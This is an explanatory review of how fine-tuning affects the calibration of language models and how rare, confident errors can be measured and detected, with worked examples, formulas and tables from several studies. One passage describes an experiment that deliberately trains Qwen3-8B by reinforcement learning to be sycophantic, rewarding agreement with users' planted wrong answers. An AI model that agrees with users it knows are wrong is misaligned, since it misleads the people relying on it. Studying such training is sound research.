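# Calibration and detection of rare, confident failures in fine-tuned language models

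## What makes a failure rare and confident

After a large language model's initial training on text, developers usually fine-tune it to follow instructions and keep to rules. Fine-tuning generally makes the model break the rules less often, but some of the remaining failures carry high confidence, and a system that accepts confident outputs without checking them will let these failures through. When failures are rare, it is difficult both to calibrate the model, so that its confidence matches its accuracy, and to detect the individual outputs that are wrong. A test of ordinary size may contain no failures, and a reviewer may read thousands of correct outputs before finding a wrong one.

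### From predicting text to following rules

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes pre-training as repeated prediction of the next token across a large text collection, during which the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its learned numerical weights) to reduce the error. To generate text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, a decoding rule picks one, and the model repeats the calculation on the lengthened text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so two runs of the same prompt can give different answers. For an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write the probability of the whole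 answer as a product over its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token number t once the prompt and all earlier tokens are in place. Pre-training yields a base model. It continues a text plausibly, but it may well continue a question with more questions.

Fine-tuning commonly runs through three stages, which *WildTrace* (2026) describes. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and works from example answers: for each prompt, training raises the probability of the tokens in a well-made response. Preference optimisation then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer and updates the language model on that model's scores.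 Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on complex instructions, gives its loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the other answer. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. The loss falls when the probability of $y_w$, relative to the reference model, increases more than that of $y_l$. The formula has no term for whether the preferred answer is true.

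Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards usually comes last. The model generates answers, and a program scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report, on a family of open models, applies such rewards to mathematics, code and precise instruction following, where a program can check the result. The fine-tuning stages together use little data compared with pre-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pre-trained on 6 trillion tokens, while its instruction-following version was trained on about 2.2 million example answers and 260,000 preference pairs.

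Fine-tuning is a small amount of training, but it can change next-token probabilities drastically. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a choice among 30 numbers, a task with no right answer. An even spread would give each number a probability of 0.033. Every tuned model was further from an even spread than its base model, and one gave a single number a probability of 0.9996.

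Compliance covers any demand that such training can teach a model to meet. The demand may be an instruction about the format or length of an answer. It may also be a safety rule. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, test the rule that a model should not explain how to make chlorine gas. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study a security rule. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write code that compares two secret strings in constant time. An ordinary equality test can finish sooner when the strings differ early, so its running time can leak information about the secret. The model fails whenever it writes the ordinary test.

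Fine-tuning reduces many kinds of failure. Türkoğlu cites InstructGPT, an early fine-tuned version of GPT-3, which still added information absent from its source text in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The failure rate doesn't measure how confident InstructGPT was in those answers.

### Four things called confidence

Sequence confidence comes from the token probabilities. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, a study of confident factual errors, compute it as the geometric mean

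$$\bar{p} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T\right)^{1/T}$$

which removes the penalty that a plain product puts on long answers. The averaging has a cost. In a 50-token answer with 49 tokens at 0.999 and one at 0.1, the mean comes to 0.954, although the token at 0.1 may be the very name or number that the user asked for. The score also depends on the text in front of the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, scored identical answers from five models in two contexts. The mean score was 0.149 when a bare question preceded the answer and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced it.

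Stated confidence is the number or phrase that a model gives when a user asks how sure it is. Like any other output, it need not follow the token probabilities. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probabilities of the chosen options. Across individual items, the correlation averaged 0.135, where 1 means perfect linear agreement and 0 means no linear relation.

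A tester can measure agreement without access to the model's probabilities by running the same prompt repeatedly and taking the share of runs that give the most common answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 runs on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Even random guessing among four options produces agreement of about a quarter or more, so the share is not a probability of being right.

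Readers first notice a model's tone, which may be flat or softened by "perhaps" or "I think". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each hedge has its own stable meaning within a given model. For each hedge, they took the sentences containing it and averaged the agreement among the model's repeated answers. These averages differed little between hedges in all 13 models, with a standard deviation of at most 29% of their mean. A reader therefore learns little from a model's choice of hedge, though the models did rank hedged and unhedged sentences with some consistency.

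The four measures of confidence can disagree widely, as an invented example shows. A user asks where a minor novelist was born, and the model answers "She was born in Lyon." The correct answer is Nantes. The model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.60 and each of the other five tokens 0.99, so sequence confidence is 0.91 because the easy words raise the average. The answer contains no hedging, and when asked how confident it is, the model replies "95%". Yet in ten sampled runs, only about six name Lyon, and the rest name various other towns. A system that accepts outputs at 0.90 or above would accept this error if it used sequence confidence or stated confidence, but would reject it if it used agreement.

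The opposite pattern also occurs. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) examined questions that models had answered falsely. For 39% to 99% of them, depending on the dataset, all the repeated answers had the same meaning. Among questions with this complete agreement, token-level uncertainty was still typically higher for false answers than for true ones on six of seven datasets, though with much overlap.

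Papers define "confident error" differently because they use different confidence signals. Huang and colleagues count wrong answers with a sequence confidence of at least 0.95. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, count wrong answers that express no uncertainty in words, which would include one with a sequence confidence of 0.4. From here on, a confident error means a wrong output whose confidence is above the threshold at which a system accepts outputs without a check, and each use of the term must name the signal that the threshold applies to.

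### Rare across inputs, rare across samples

A service that answers one million requests a day and fails on 1 in 10,000 produces about 100 failures every day. A test of 2,000 requests from the same traffic has an expected 0.2 failures, and the chance that the model gets a perfect score is (1 − 0.0001)^2000, or 82%. These sizes are plausible, since Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the daily load of language models in use at billions. Separate statistical bounds govern how much a tester can conclude from zero failures.

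A failure rate doesn't show how failures are distributed across inputs. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of an input as the probability that an output sampled from the model shows a given behaviour. The overall rate is the average of these probabilities over all inputs. An average of 1 in 100,000 could mean that one input in 100,000 fails every time and the others never fail, which makes the failure rare across inputs. It could also mean that every input fails in one run out of 100,000, which makes the failure rare across samples.

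Failures that are rare across inputs require different tests from failures that are rare across samples from the same input. Suppose a tester picks 1,000 inputs and runs each of them 100 times, for 100,000 runs in all. If one input in 100,000 triggers the failure, there is a 99% chance that the test set misses every such input, and the repeated runs add nothing. If each input instead fails in one run out of 100,000, the same test has a 63% chance of showing at least one failure, as would running a single input 100,000 times. Testers therefore need new inputs to find the first kind of failure, but can look for the second with more runs or by reading the token probabilities directly. Jones and colleagues note that when a tester knows which string counts as a failure, one pass through the model gives that string's probability.

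Two of their measures keep these cases apart. Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, it is 1 in 100,000 in the case of the input that always fails and zero where the risk is spread evenly. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n inputs runs once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - p_{\text{elicit}}(x_i)\bigr)$$

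With the evenly spread risk, the chance of at least one failure in one million requests exceeds 99.99%, although no single input looks dangerous. Real models mix both patterns. Jones and colleagues found many queries with elicitation probabilities above zero but below 0.01, including some that the model refused in most runs.

If an input produces the same wrong answer in nearly every run, that answer has a high probability. When Huang and colleagues resampled the confident errors of fine-tuned models ten times each, 68.4% of them came back with the same false name. A failure that appears once in 100,000 runs of one input must contain some improbable token. In the constant-time task, the right solution begins with the name of a library and the wrong one with the name of a variable, so they differ from the first token. If the wrong first token has a probability of 0.00001 and three near-certain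 tokens follow, the sequence confidence is about 0.06, and any sensible threshold stops the output. But if the same improbable token occurs in an answer of 230 otherwise certain tokens, the sequence confidence is 0.95, so a check on long outputs has to look at single tokens as well as the mean.

The decoding method also affects whether a rare failure appears. Greedy decoding removes a failure if the wrong branch is always the less probable one, but it doesn't help on inputs where the wrong branch is more probable. Sampling can still take the rare branch, and measuring how often it does takes many runs. Reichherzer and colleagues report that 2,000 runs of the constant-time prompt typically show no failures from either the base model or the fine-tuned one, which isn't enough to establish either model's failure rate. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to show by direct sampling that fine-tuning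 had made the failure rarer.

A failure may also depend on how a request is worded. Kim and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and decoding settings. They call the error a semantic illusion if any variant produces the right answer, and a confabulation if every variant produces a wrong answer without any expression of doubt. Some untried wording might still produce the right answer, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit on the share of errors that no rewording can correct.

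### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are right. Calibration therefore describes a set of answers, not any single answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. The same problem arises when errors are rare. A model that is right 99.9% of the time and always reports 99.9% makes 1,000 errors in a million answers. With a confidence threshold of 0.99, the system accepts all million answers, and with a threshold of 0.9995 it refers them all for review.

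This model lacks discrimination, the ability of a signal to rank failures as more suspicious than successes. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A constant confidence scores 0.5, which is chance. A model can also have perfect discrimination but poor calibration. If every right answer had a confidence of 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5, the AUROC would be 1, but the confidences would be far too low for a model that is right 99.9% of the time.

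Measurements on real models show the same separation. In Kim and Kang's comparison, changing the context barely affected the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token scores, which was 0.309 and 0.308, but raised their AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A tester who looked only at calibration would have missed the scores' improvement from barely better than chance to moderately useful.

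For the service with a million requests a day, good calibration would put the average confidence near 0.9999, which predicts about 100 failures a day but doesn't identify them. Identifying failures this rare requires very good discrimination. Even with an AUROC of 0.9, about 100,000 correct outputs would, on average, rank as more suspicious than a given failure.

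## Comparing confidence before and after fine-tuning

To find out whether fine-tuning has made a model's errors more confident, a tester gives the same questions to the versions from before and after fine-tuning, has a grader mark the answers, and compares the confidence of the wrong ones. A careless choice at any of these steps can create a false difference between the versions or hide a real one.

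### Setting up the comparison

Confidence and error rates depend heavily on the questions. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, mostly about well-known subjects, Huang and colleagues found that 13.20% of one model's answers were confident errors. On their full set of 22,267 questions, the figure was 7.25%. They attribute the gap partly to answer length, since correct answers averaged 3.2 tokens in the pilot and 4.5 in the full set. If a model answers different samples before and after fine-tuning, the difference in questions alone could produce a gap of this size.

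The two checkpoints (saved sets of parameters) must belong to the same line of training, and their names can be misleading. For example, Qwen3-8B is the fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B-Base, so a tester looking for the base model could pick Qwen3-8B by mistake.

Both versions should use the same decoding method and the same limit on answer length. Greedy decoding is a good choice because it gives the same answers on every run, so random sampling can't explain a difference between the versions.

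The tester also needs to measure confidence the same way in both versions. For sequence confidence, programs usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities and exponentiate the result. This gives the geometric mean of the probabilities without multiplying many small numbers, whose product could round to zero.

Fine-tuning often changes the length of a model's answers, which in turn changes the confidence score. One fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B replied in sentences of about ten tokens. Ordinary words in those sentences, such as "the" and "official", had probabilities of roughly 0.70 to 0.85, which lowered its scores. At a threshold of 0.95, this version made 13 confident errors and its base model made 186. At 0.80, it made 1,473 and the base model made 1,341. A tester can limit this effect by asking both versions for just the answer and by also comparing the probabilities of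 the first answer token.

The last choice is the grader. Huang and colleagues used a program that accepts an answer if it matches any name that Wikidata, a public database, lists for the right person or thing. Such a program can reject "Khalil Gibran" because the list has only "Kahlil Gibran", and it may accept an answer that mentions a wrong name alongside the right one. When confident errors are few, a handful of grading mistakes can change the result, so people have to check a sample. Two annotators read 500 of the confident errors in this study and confirmed that 493 were false statements. Their sample contained only answers that the program had rejected, so it can't be used to estimate how many wrong answers the program accepted.

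### Why ECE misses rare failures

To compute the expected calibration error, a tester sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin m, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. The result depends on the choice of bins, and overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out.

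ECE weights each bin by its share of the answers, so rare failures have almost no weight. Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 100 are wrong, and its confidence in every right answer is 0.9999 both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raises its confidence in the wrong answers from 0.55 to 0.9999. Rejecting answers with confidence below 0.95 would stop all 100 errors before fine-tuning and none afterwards. Yet ECE improves from 0.000155 to zero, because all the answers now fall in one bin, whose accuracy and average confidence are both 0.9999.

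The formula also limits how much ECE can change. Changing the confidence of one wrong answer alters the sums for the bin it leaves and the bin it enters by at most 1/N each. If one answer in 10,000 is a failure, changing the failures' confidence can change ECE by at most 0.0002. Papers usually report ECE to two or three decimal places, so a change this small would rarely show.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

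$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

In the invented example, the Brier score does get worse, from 0.00003 to 0.0001, but a change that small would disappear in rounding.

A tester therefore has to report what happens at the acceptance threshold. If the system accepts *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones and withholds *c* wrong ones, then *b* is the number of confident errors. The ratio *b*/(*a* + *b*) is the error rate among accepted answers, which matters to anyone who relies on them. The ratio *b*/(*b* + *c*) is the share of all errors that get past the threshold, and it rises from 0 to 100% in the example. The tester should also report the coverage, (*a* + *b*)/N, because a model can avoid confident errors by giving almost no confident answers.

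### Confident errors in five model pairs

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues published such counts for five pairs of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from PopQA, which is built from database entries about people, places and works, and from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. At a sequence confidence threshold of 0.95, the models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after fine-tuning. The table gives the figures before and after fine-tuning, and its two middle columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

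| Model pair | Confident errors | Wrong among accepted answers | Share of all errors above threshold | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.9% → 10.5% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 52.3% → 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.4% → 12.8% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 45.9% → 37.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.4% → 4.9% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 55.3% → 45.6% |
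| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.6% → 4.8% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 57.7% → 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 1.0% → 16.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 51.0% → 43.4% |

Qwen3-8B shows the largest increase. Its base model gave 1,935 answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, and 50 of them (2.6%) were wrong. The fine-tuned model gave 6,908 such answers, and 1,768 of them (25.6%) were wrong. The number of wrong answers below the threshold rose only from 11,986 to 11,993. Errors at or above the threshold went from 0.4% of all errors (50 of 12,036) to 12.8% (1,768 of 13,761).

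The factor of 35 is the product of two changes. At the same threshold, a system would accept 3.6 times as many answers from the fine-tuned model, and each accepted answer would be 9.9 times as likely to be wrong. Fine-tuning also raised the number of confident right answers from 1,885 to 5,140.

Confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages have between 10 and 10,000 views a month. The base models were often wrong about these subjects too, but they gave their wrong answers low probabilities.

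### Problems with the counts

The evidence that confident errors increase after fine-tuning is stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its tables give inconsistent counts. The main table gives Qwen3-8B 50 confident errors before fine-tuning and 1,768 after, while the prompt comparison and the breakdown by dataset give 92 before and 924 after for the same model and questions. For the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, three tables imply counts of 38, 23 and 63. An appendix also gives 1,615 confident errors for what it calls the unaligned base model of Mistral-7B, close to the count for the fine-tuned model.

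Chance probably doesn't explain these conflicts, because greedy decoding should reproduce the counts almost exactly. The headline range can't be used to check the counts either, because the main table and the prompt comparison assign the same factors to different models. The main table lists a factor of 35.4 for Qwen3-8B and 10.0 for Mistral-Nemo-12B, while the prompt comparison lists 35.4 for LLaMA-3-8B and 10.0 for Qwen3-8B.

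The conflict matters most for the error rate among accepted answers. For Qwen3-8B, that rate is 1.3% before fine-tuning and 8.1% after, based on the counts in the breakdown by dataset, compared with 2.6% and 25.6% in the main table. With the same counts, the share of all errors that are above the threshold rises from 0.7% to 8.5%. Fine-tuning still makes both rates much worse, but the final error rate among accepted answers is about a third of the main table's figure.

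Another objection is that accuracy falls by 8 to 11 percentage points in the main table, and a model that makes more errors will also make more confident ones. This effect is small. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B made 1.14 times as many errors, but each error was 31 times as likely to pass the threshold. The breakdown by dataset also contradicts the fall in accuracy, as it shows the same model improving from 34.2% to 43.8% on PopQA and from 50.2% to 61.1% on TriviaQA. Only a rerun with the published code could show which figures are right.

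The two versions also received different prompts. The base models received an instruction and two solved examples, with the answers "George Orwell" and "Paris", before each question. The fine-tuned models received the instruction and the question in their chat format, without the examples. This difference could explain some of the increase, but when the authors removed the chat format in their own check, the fine-tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

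Fine-tuned models give more answers of every kind with confidence above 0.95, and an operator could respond by raising the threshold. A comparison at one fixed threshold also doesn't account for this. When Huang and colleagues kept only the most confident 70% of the accepted answers from the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, 18% were still wrong. But those answers covered about 22% of all questions, while the base model's answers above 0.95 covered 8.7%. The two models' error rates could therefore be closer at equal coverage than the table suggests.

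The small base counts also add some uncertainty. If the counts vary as independent random events do, the factor of 35 for Qwen3-8B has a 95% interval of roughly 27 to 47. The human audit of 100 confident errors per pair helps little here. If the annotators drew those errors from both versions together, only about three of the 100 for Qwen3-8B would have come from the base model.

Finally, the fine-tuned models in this study got more than half of the questions wrong, so their errors are not rare. The questions also test factual knowledge rather than rule-following. These counts therefore don't show whether a model that breaks a security rule once in 10,000 outputs does so with more confidence after fine-tuning.

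### Other comparisons

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report compared the model's calibration curves before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback and found that the training made calibration worse. Later studies have found the same with open models and other measures of confidence.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They used the probabilities of the four option letters as the model's confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) over all four options, not just the chosen one. After fine-tuning, accuracy was higher but calibration was worse in every pair.

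| Model pair | Accuracy | ECE | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 → 0.167 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 → 0.109 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 → 0.242 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 → 0.137 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 → 0.421 | 0.360 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 → 0.245 | 0.143 |

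These results are more direct evidence against the objection about accuracy than the figures for Qwen3-8B, because a loss of accuracy can't explain a rise in ECE when accuracy has improved. Stated confidence also became less calibrated, with the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B's percentage estimates rising from 0.173 to 0.414.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports larger increases in ECE on MMLU-Pro. Across seven model pairs from the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 families, ECE rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66, while accuracy rose in some pairs and fell in others. The paper attributes the change to higher confidence scores. On GPQA, the models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% with no comparable gain in accuracy.

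Both studies include the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Its ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.25 on MMLU and from 0.04 to 0.48 on MMLU-Pro, so an ECE value is hard to interpret without knowing the questions and the definition of ECE used. *BaseCal* (2026) shows calibration plots for three model families on TriviaQA and likewise concludes that fine-tuning can cause systematic overconfidence.

Fine-tuning does not worsen calibration on every task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports results for eight pairs on a task in which the model assigns a user's request to a category. With 500 requests and sequence-level confidence, ECE was higher after fine-tuning in five pairs and lower in three. In two of those three, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, it fell by roughly half. Hu and colleagues had tested the same two pairs on MMLU-Pro, where ECE rose from 0.04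 to 0.47 and from 0.06 to 0.45. One possible reason for the difference is that calibration had more room to improve on the classification task. The base version of Qwen2.5-3B already had an ECE of 0.220 there, perhaps because a model that only continues text handles such requests poorly. A tester therefore has to measure the direction of the change for each new task.

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users who are wrong. Each training prompt contained a planted wrong answer. The reward was +1 for agreeing with that answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after. The increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), which means that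 a difference at least this large would be unsurprising if training had no effect. This small test therefore leaves open whether the training changed the model's calibration.

The 95% intervals for the two values were 0.075 to 0.126 and 0.082 to 0.135. With intervals that wide, the experiment could have detected only a much larger change. It provides no evidence of a collapse, but it doesn't rule out a modest loss of calibration. Training was also short (750 steps), and before it began the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts.

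Sahoo describes the starting model as a base model with "raw pretrained weights", but names the checkpoint as Qwen3-8B and attributes the weak effect to the model's existing instruction tuning. The experiment therefore seems to measure the effect of extra training on an already fine-tuned model, so its result can't be used as evidence against the base-to-tuned comparisons.

### Calibration of current frontier models

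Public tests of the largest commercial models measure stated confidence, because the companies selling access often withhold token probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and requested a probability with every answer. No model could know the answers to some of the questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model that guesses at random among the four options and reports 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875.

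Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Its ECE was 0.344, compared with 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question, the opposite of the pattern in small fine-tuned models.

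The same two leading models look far worse on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 questions written by subject experts. A results table from early 2026 lists calibration errors of 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 49% for GPT-5 Pro. The three models' accuracies range from 32% to 46%. Scale Labs, which maintains the leaderboard, calculates calibration error as the root mean square of the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, and the result can't be lower than the ECE for the same bins.

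Errors in the answer key may explain part of the difference. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the reference answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked as confidently wrong. Even so, the gap between the two tests is wide enough to show that a frontier model can be well calibrated on one set of questions and badly overconfident on harder ones.

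If a system accepts only outputs above a confidence threshold, the gap between confidence and accuracy matters more at the top of the scale than on average. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports both for a task in which models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. The average gaps were nearly equal, at 0.12 for GPT-5.2, 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest confidence level, they were 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Accepting only the most confident answers would therefore work much better with GPT-5.2, a difference the averages don't show.

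Newer commercial models may also be more consistent. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares successive GPT, Claude and Gemini models as judges of whether a text is faithful to its source. In the newer generation, which includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judgements agreed better with the models' stated confidence. However, agreement between two outputs of the same model doesn't show that the judgements are correct.

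These figures describe only finished frontier models, so they don't show what fine-tuning changed. Results from open models give some indication of how the effect changes with size. In the three families that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, ECE rose at most about half as much in the larger model as in the smaller one, though it still rose at 70 billion parameters. The number of confident errors need not follow the same trend. In Huang and colleagues' main table, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B made more confident errors than the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, and a larger share of its errors passed the confidence threshold.

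Thus, fine-tuning can probably also damage a larger model's token-level calibration, but there is no basis for assuming the same factor of 10 to 35. The results apply even less to stated confidence, which the commercial tests measure and developers can train separately.

Outsiders can't compare a closed model's confidence before and after fine-tuning, because the companies don't publish the base checkpoints. The developers could, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none of them.

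## Why the errors left after fine-tuning are more confident

### Selection

Fine-tuning can raise the confident share of a model's errors without changing the confidence of any answer, if it corrects a larger fraction of the hesitant errors than of the confident ones. Suppose a model makes 950 hesitant errors and 50 confident ones. If fine-tuning removes 90% of the hesitant errors and 20% of the confident ones, 95 hesitant and 40 confident errors remain, and the confident share rises from 5% to about 30%.

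Selection can only reduce the number of confident errors, so an increase must have another cause. Huang and colleagues found an increase in every model pair. In their breakdown by dataset, fine-tuning cut the hesitant errors of Qwen3-8B by 24%, from 12,987 to 9,890, but its confident errors rose from 92 to 924. To reach the same share of confident errors (8.5%) by selection alone, training would have had to keep all 92 confident errors and remove about 92% of the hesitant ones.

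Selection therefore can't fully explain the more confident errors on trivia questions, which the fine-tuned models still often got wrong. It could matter more for a model whose training removed nearly all violations of a rule. A direct test would compare a model's confidence before and after fine-tuning on each question it gets wrong both times. If selection were the only cause, that confidence wouldn't change. Huang and colleagues asked both versions the same questions but report only totals, so how much selection contributes is still unknown.

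### Weights or chat format

A fine-tuned model has different weights from its base model and usually receives its prompts in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects by running the base and fine-tuned models on MMLU with the same plain prompt, without those markers. On average, the new weights alone raised ECE by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027. The weights thus account for 83% of the average rise, although the share ranges from 43% for the larger Llama 3.1 to 99% for the smaller Qwen3.

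Huang and colleagues ran a similar check on their counts of confident errors. The last column, calculated from those counts, gives the share of the increase that was already present without the chat format.

| Model | Base model | Fine-tuned, plain prompt | Fine-tuned, chat format | Share without chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |
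| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |

The paper concludes that the weights account for most of the overconfidence. These counts narrowly support that conclusion for Mistral-7B but not for the other two models, where most of the increase appears when the chat format is added to the new weights.

The plain prompts also differed between the base and fine-tuned models, although the paper describes them as identical. The base models received an instruction and solved examples, while the fine-tuned models received only the question between "Q:" and "A:". Without examples of short answers, the fine-tuned models may have written longer ones, which could have lowered their sequence confidence and hidden some confident errors. A cleaner experiment would test both versions of each model with both prompts.

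Both studies show that the fine-tuned weights raise confidence even without the chat format. Their estimates of how much the format adds may differ because the number of cases above a confidence threshold can rise sharply while expected calibration error (ECE) barely changes.

### Confidence at each stage of training

Huang and colleagues tested four successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an openly documented series built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, to see which stage of training adds the confidence. They measured confident errors and two properties of the first answer token, entropy and margin. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens, and is zero when one token has all the probability. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The error rates among accepted answers are calculated from the paper's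 figures.

| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Wrong among accepted answers | First-token entropy | First-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4.2% | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8.0% | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| After DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| After checkable rewards | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 | 2.02 |

Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so length doesn't explain the trend. DPO added the largest number of confident errors, 363, but supervised fine-tuning had already quadrupled the count, so preference optimisation can't be the only cause.

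A second series, built on Mistral-7B, is harder to interpret because its answers grew from about 3 tokens to between 29 and 41. Huang and colleagues rely here on first-token entropy, which they treat as unaffected by answer length. It fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.70 after DPO. But a model that has learned to reply in full sentences often starts with a word like "The", and its certainty about that word is weak evidence of its certainty about the fact that follows.

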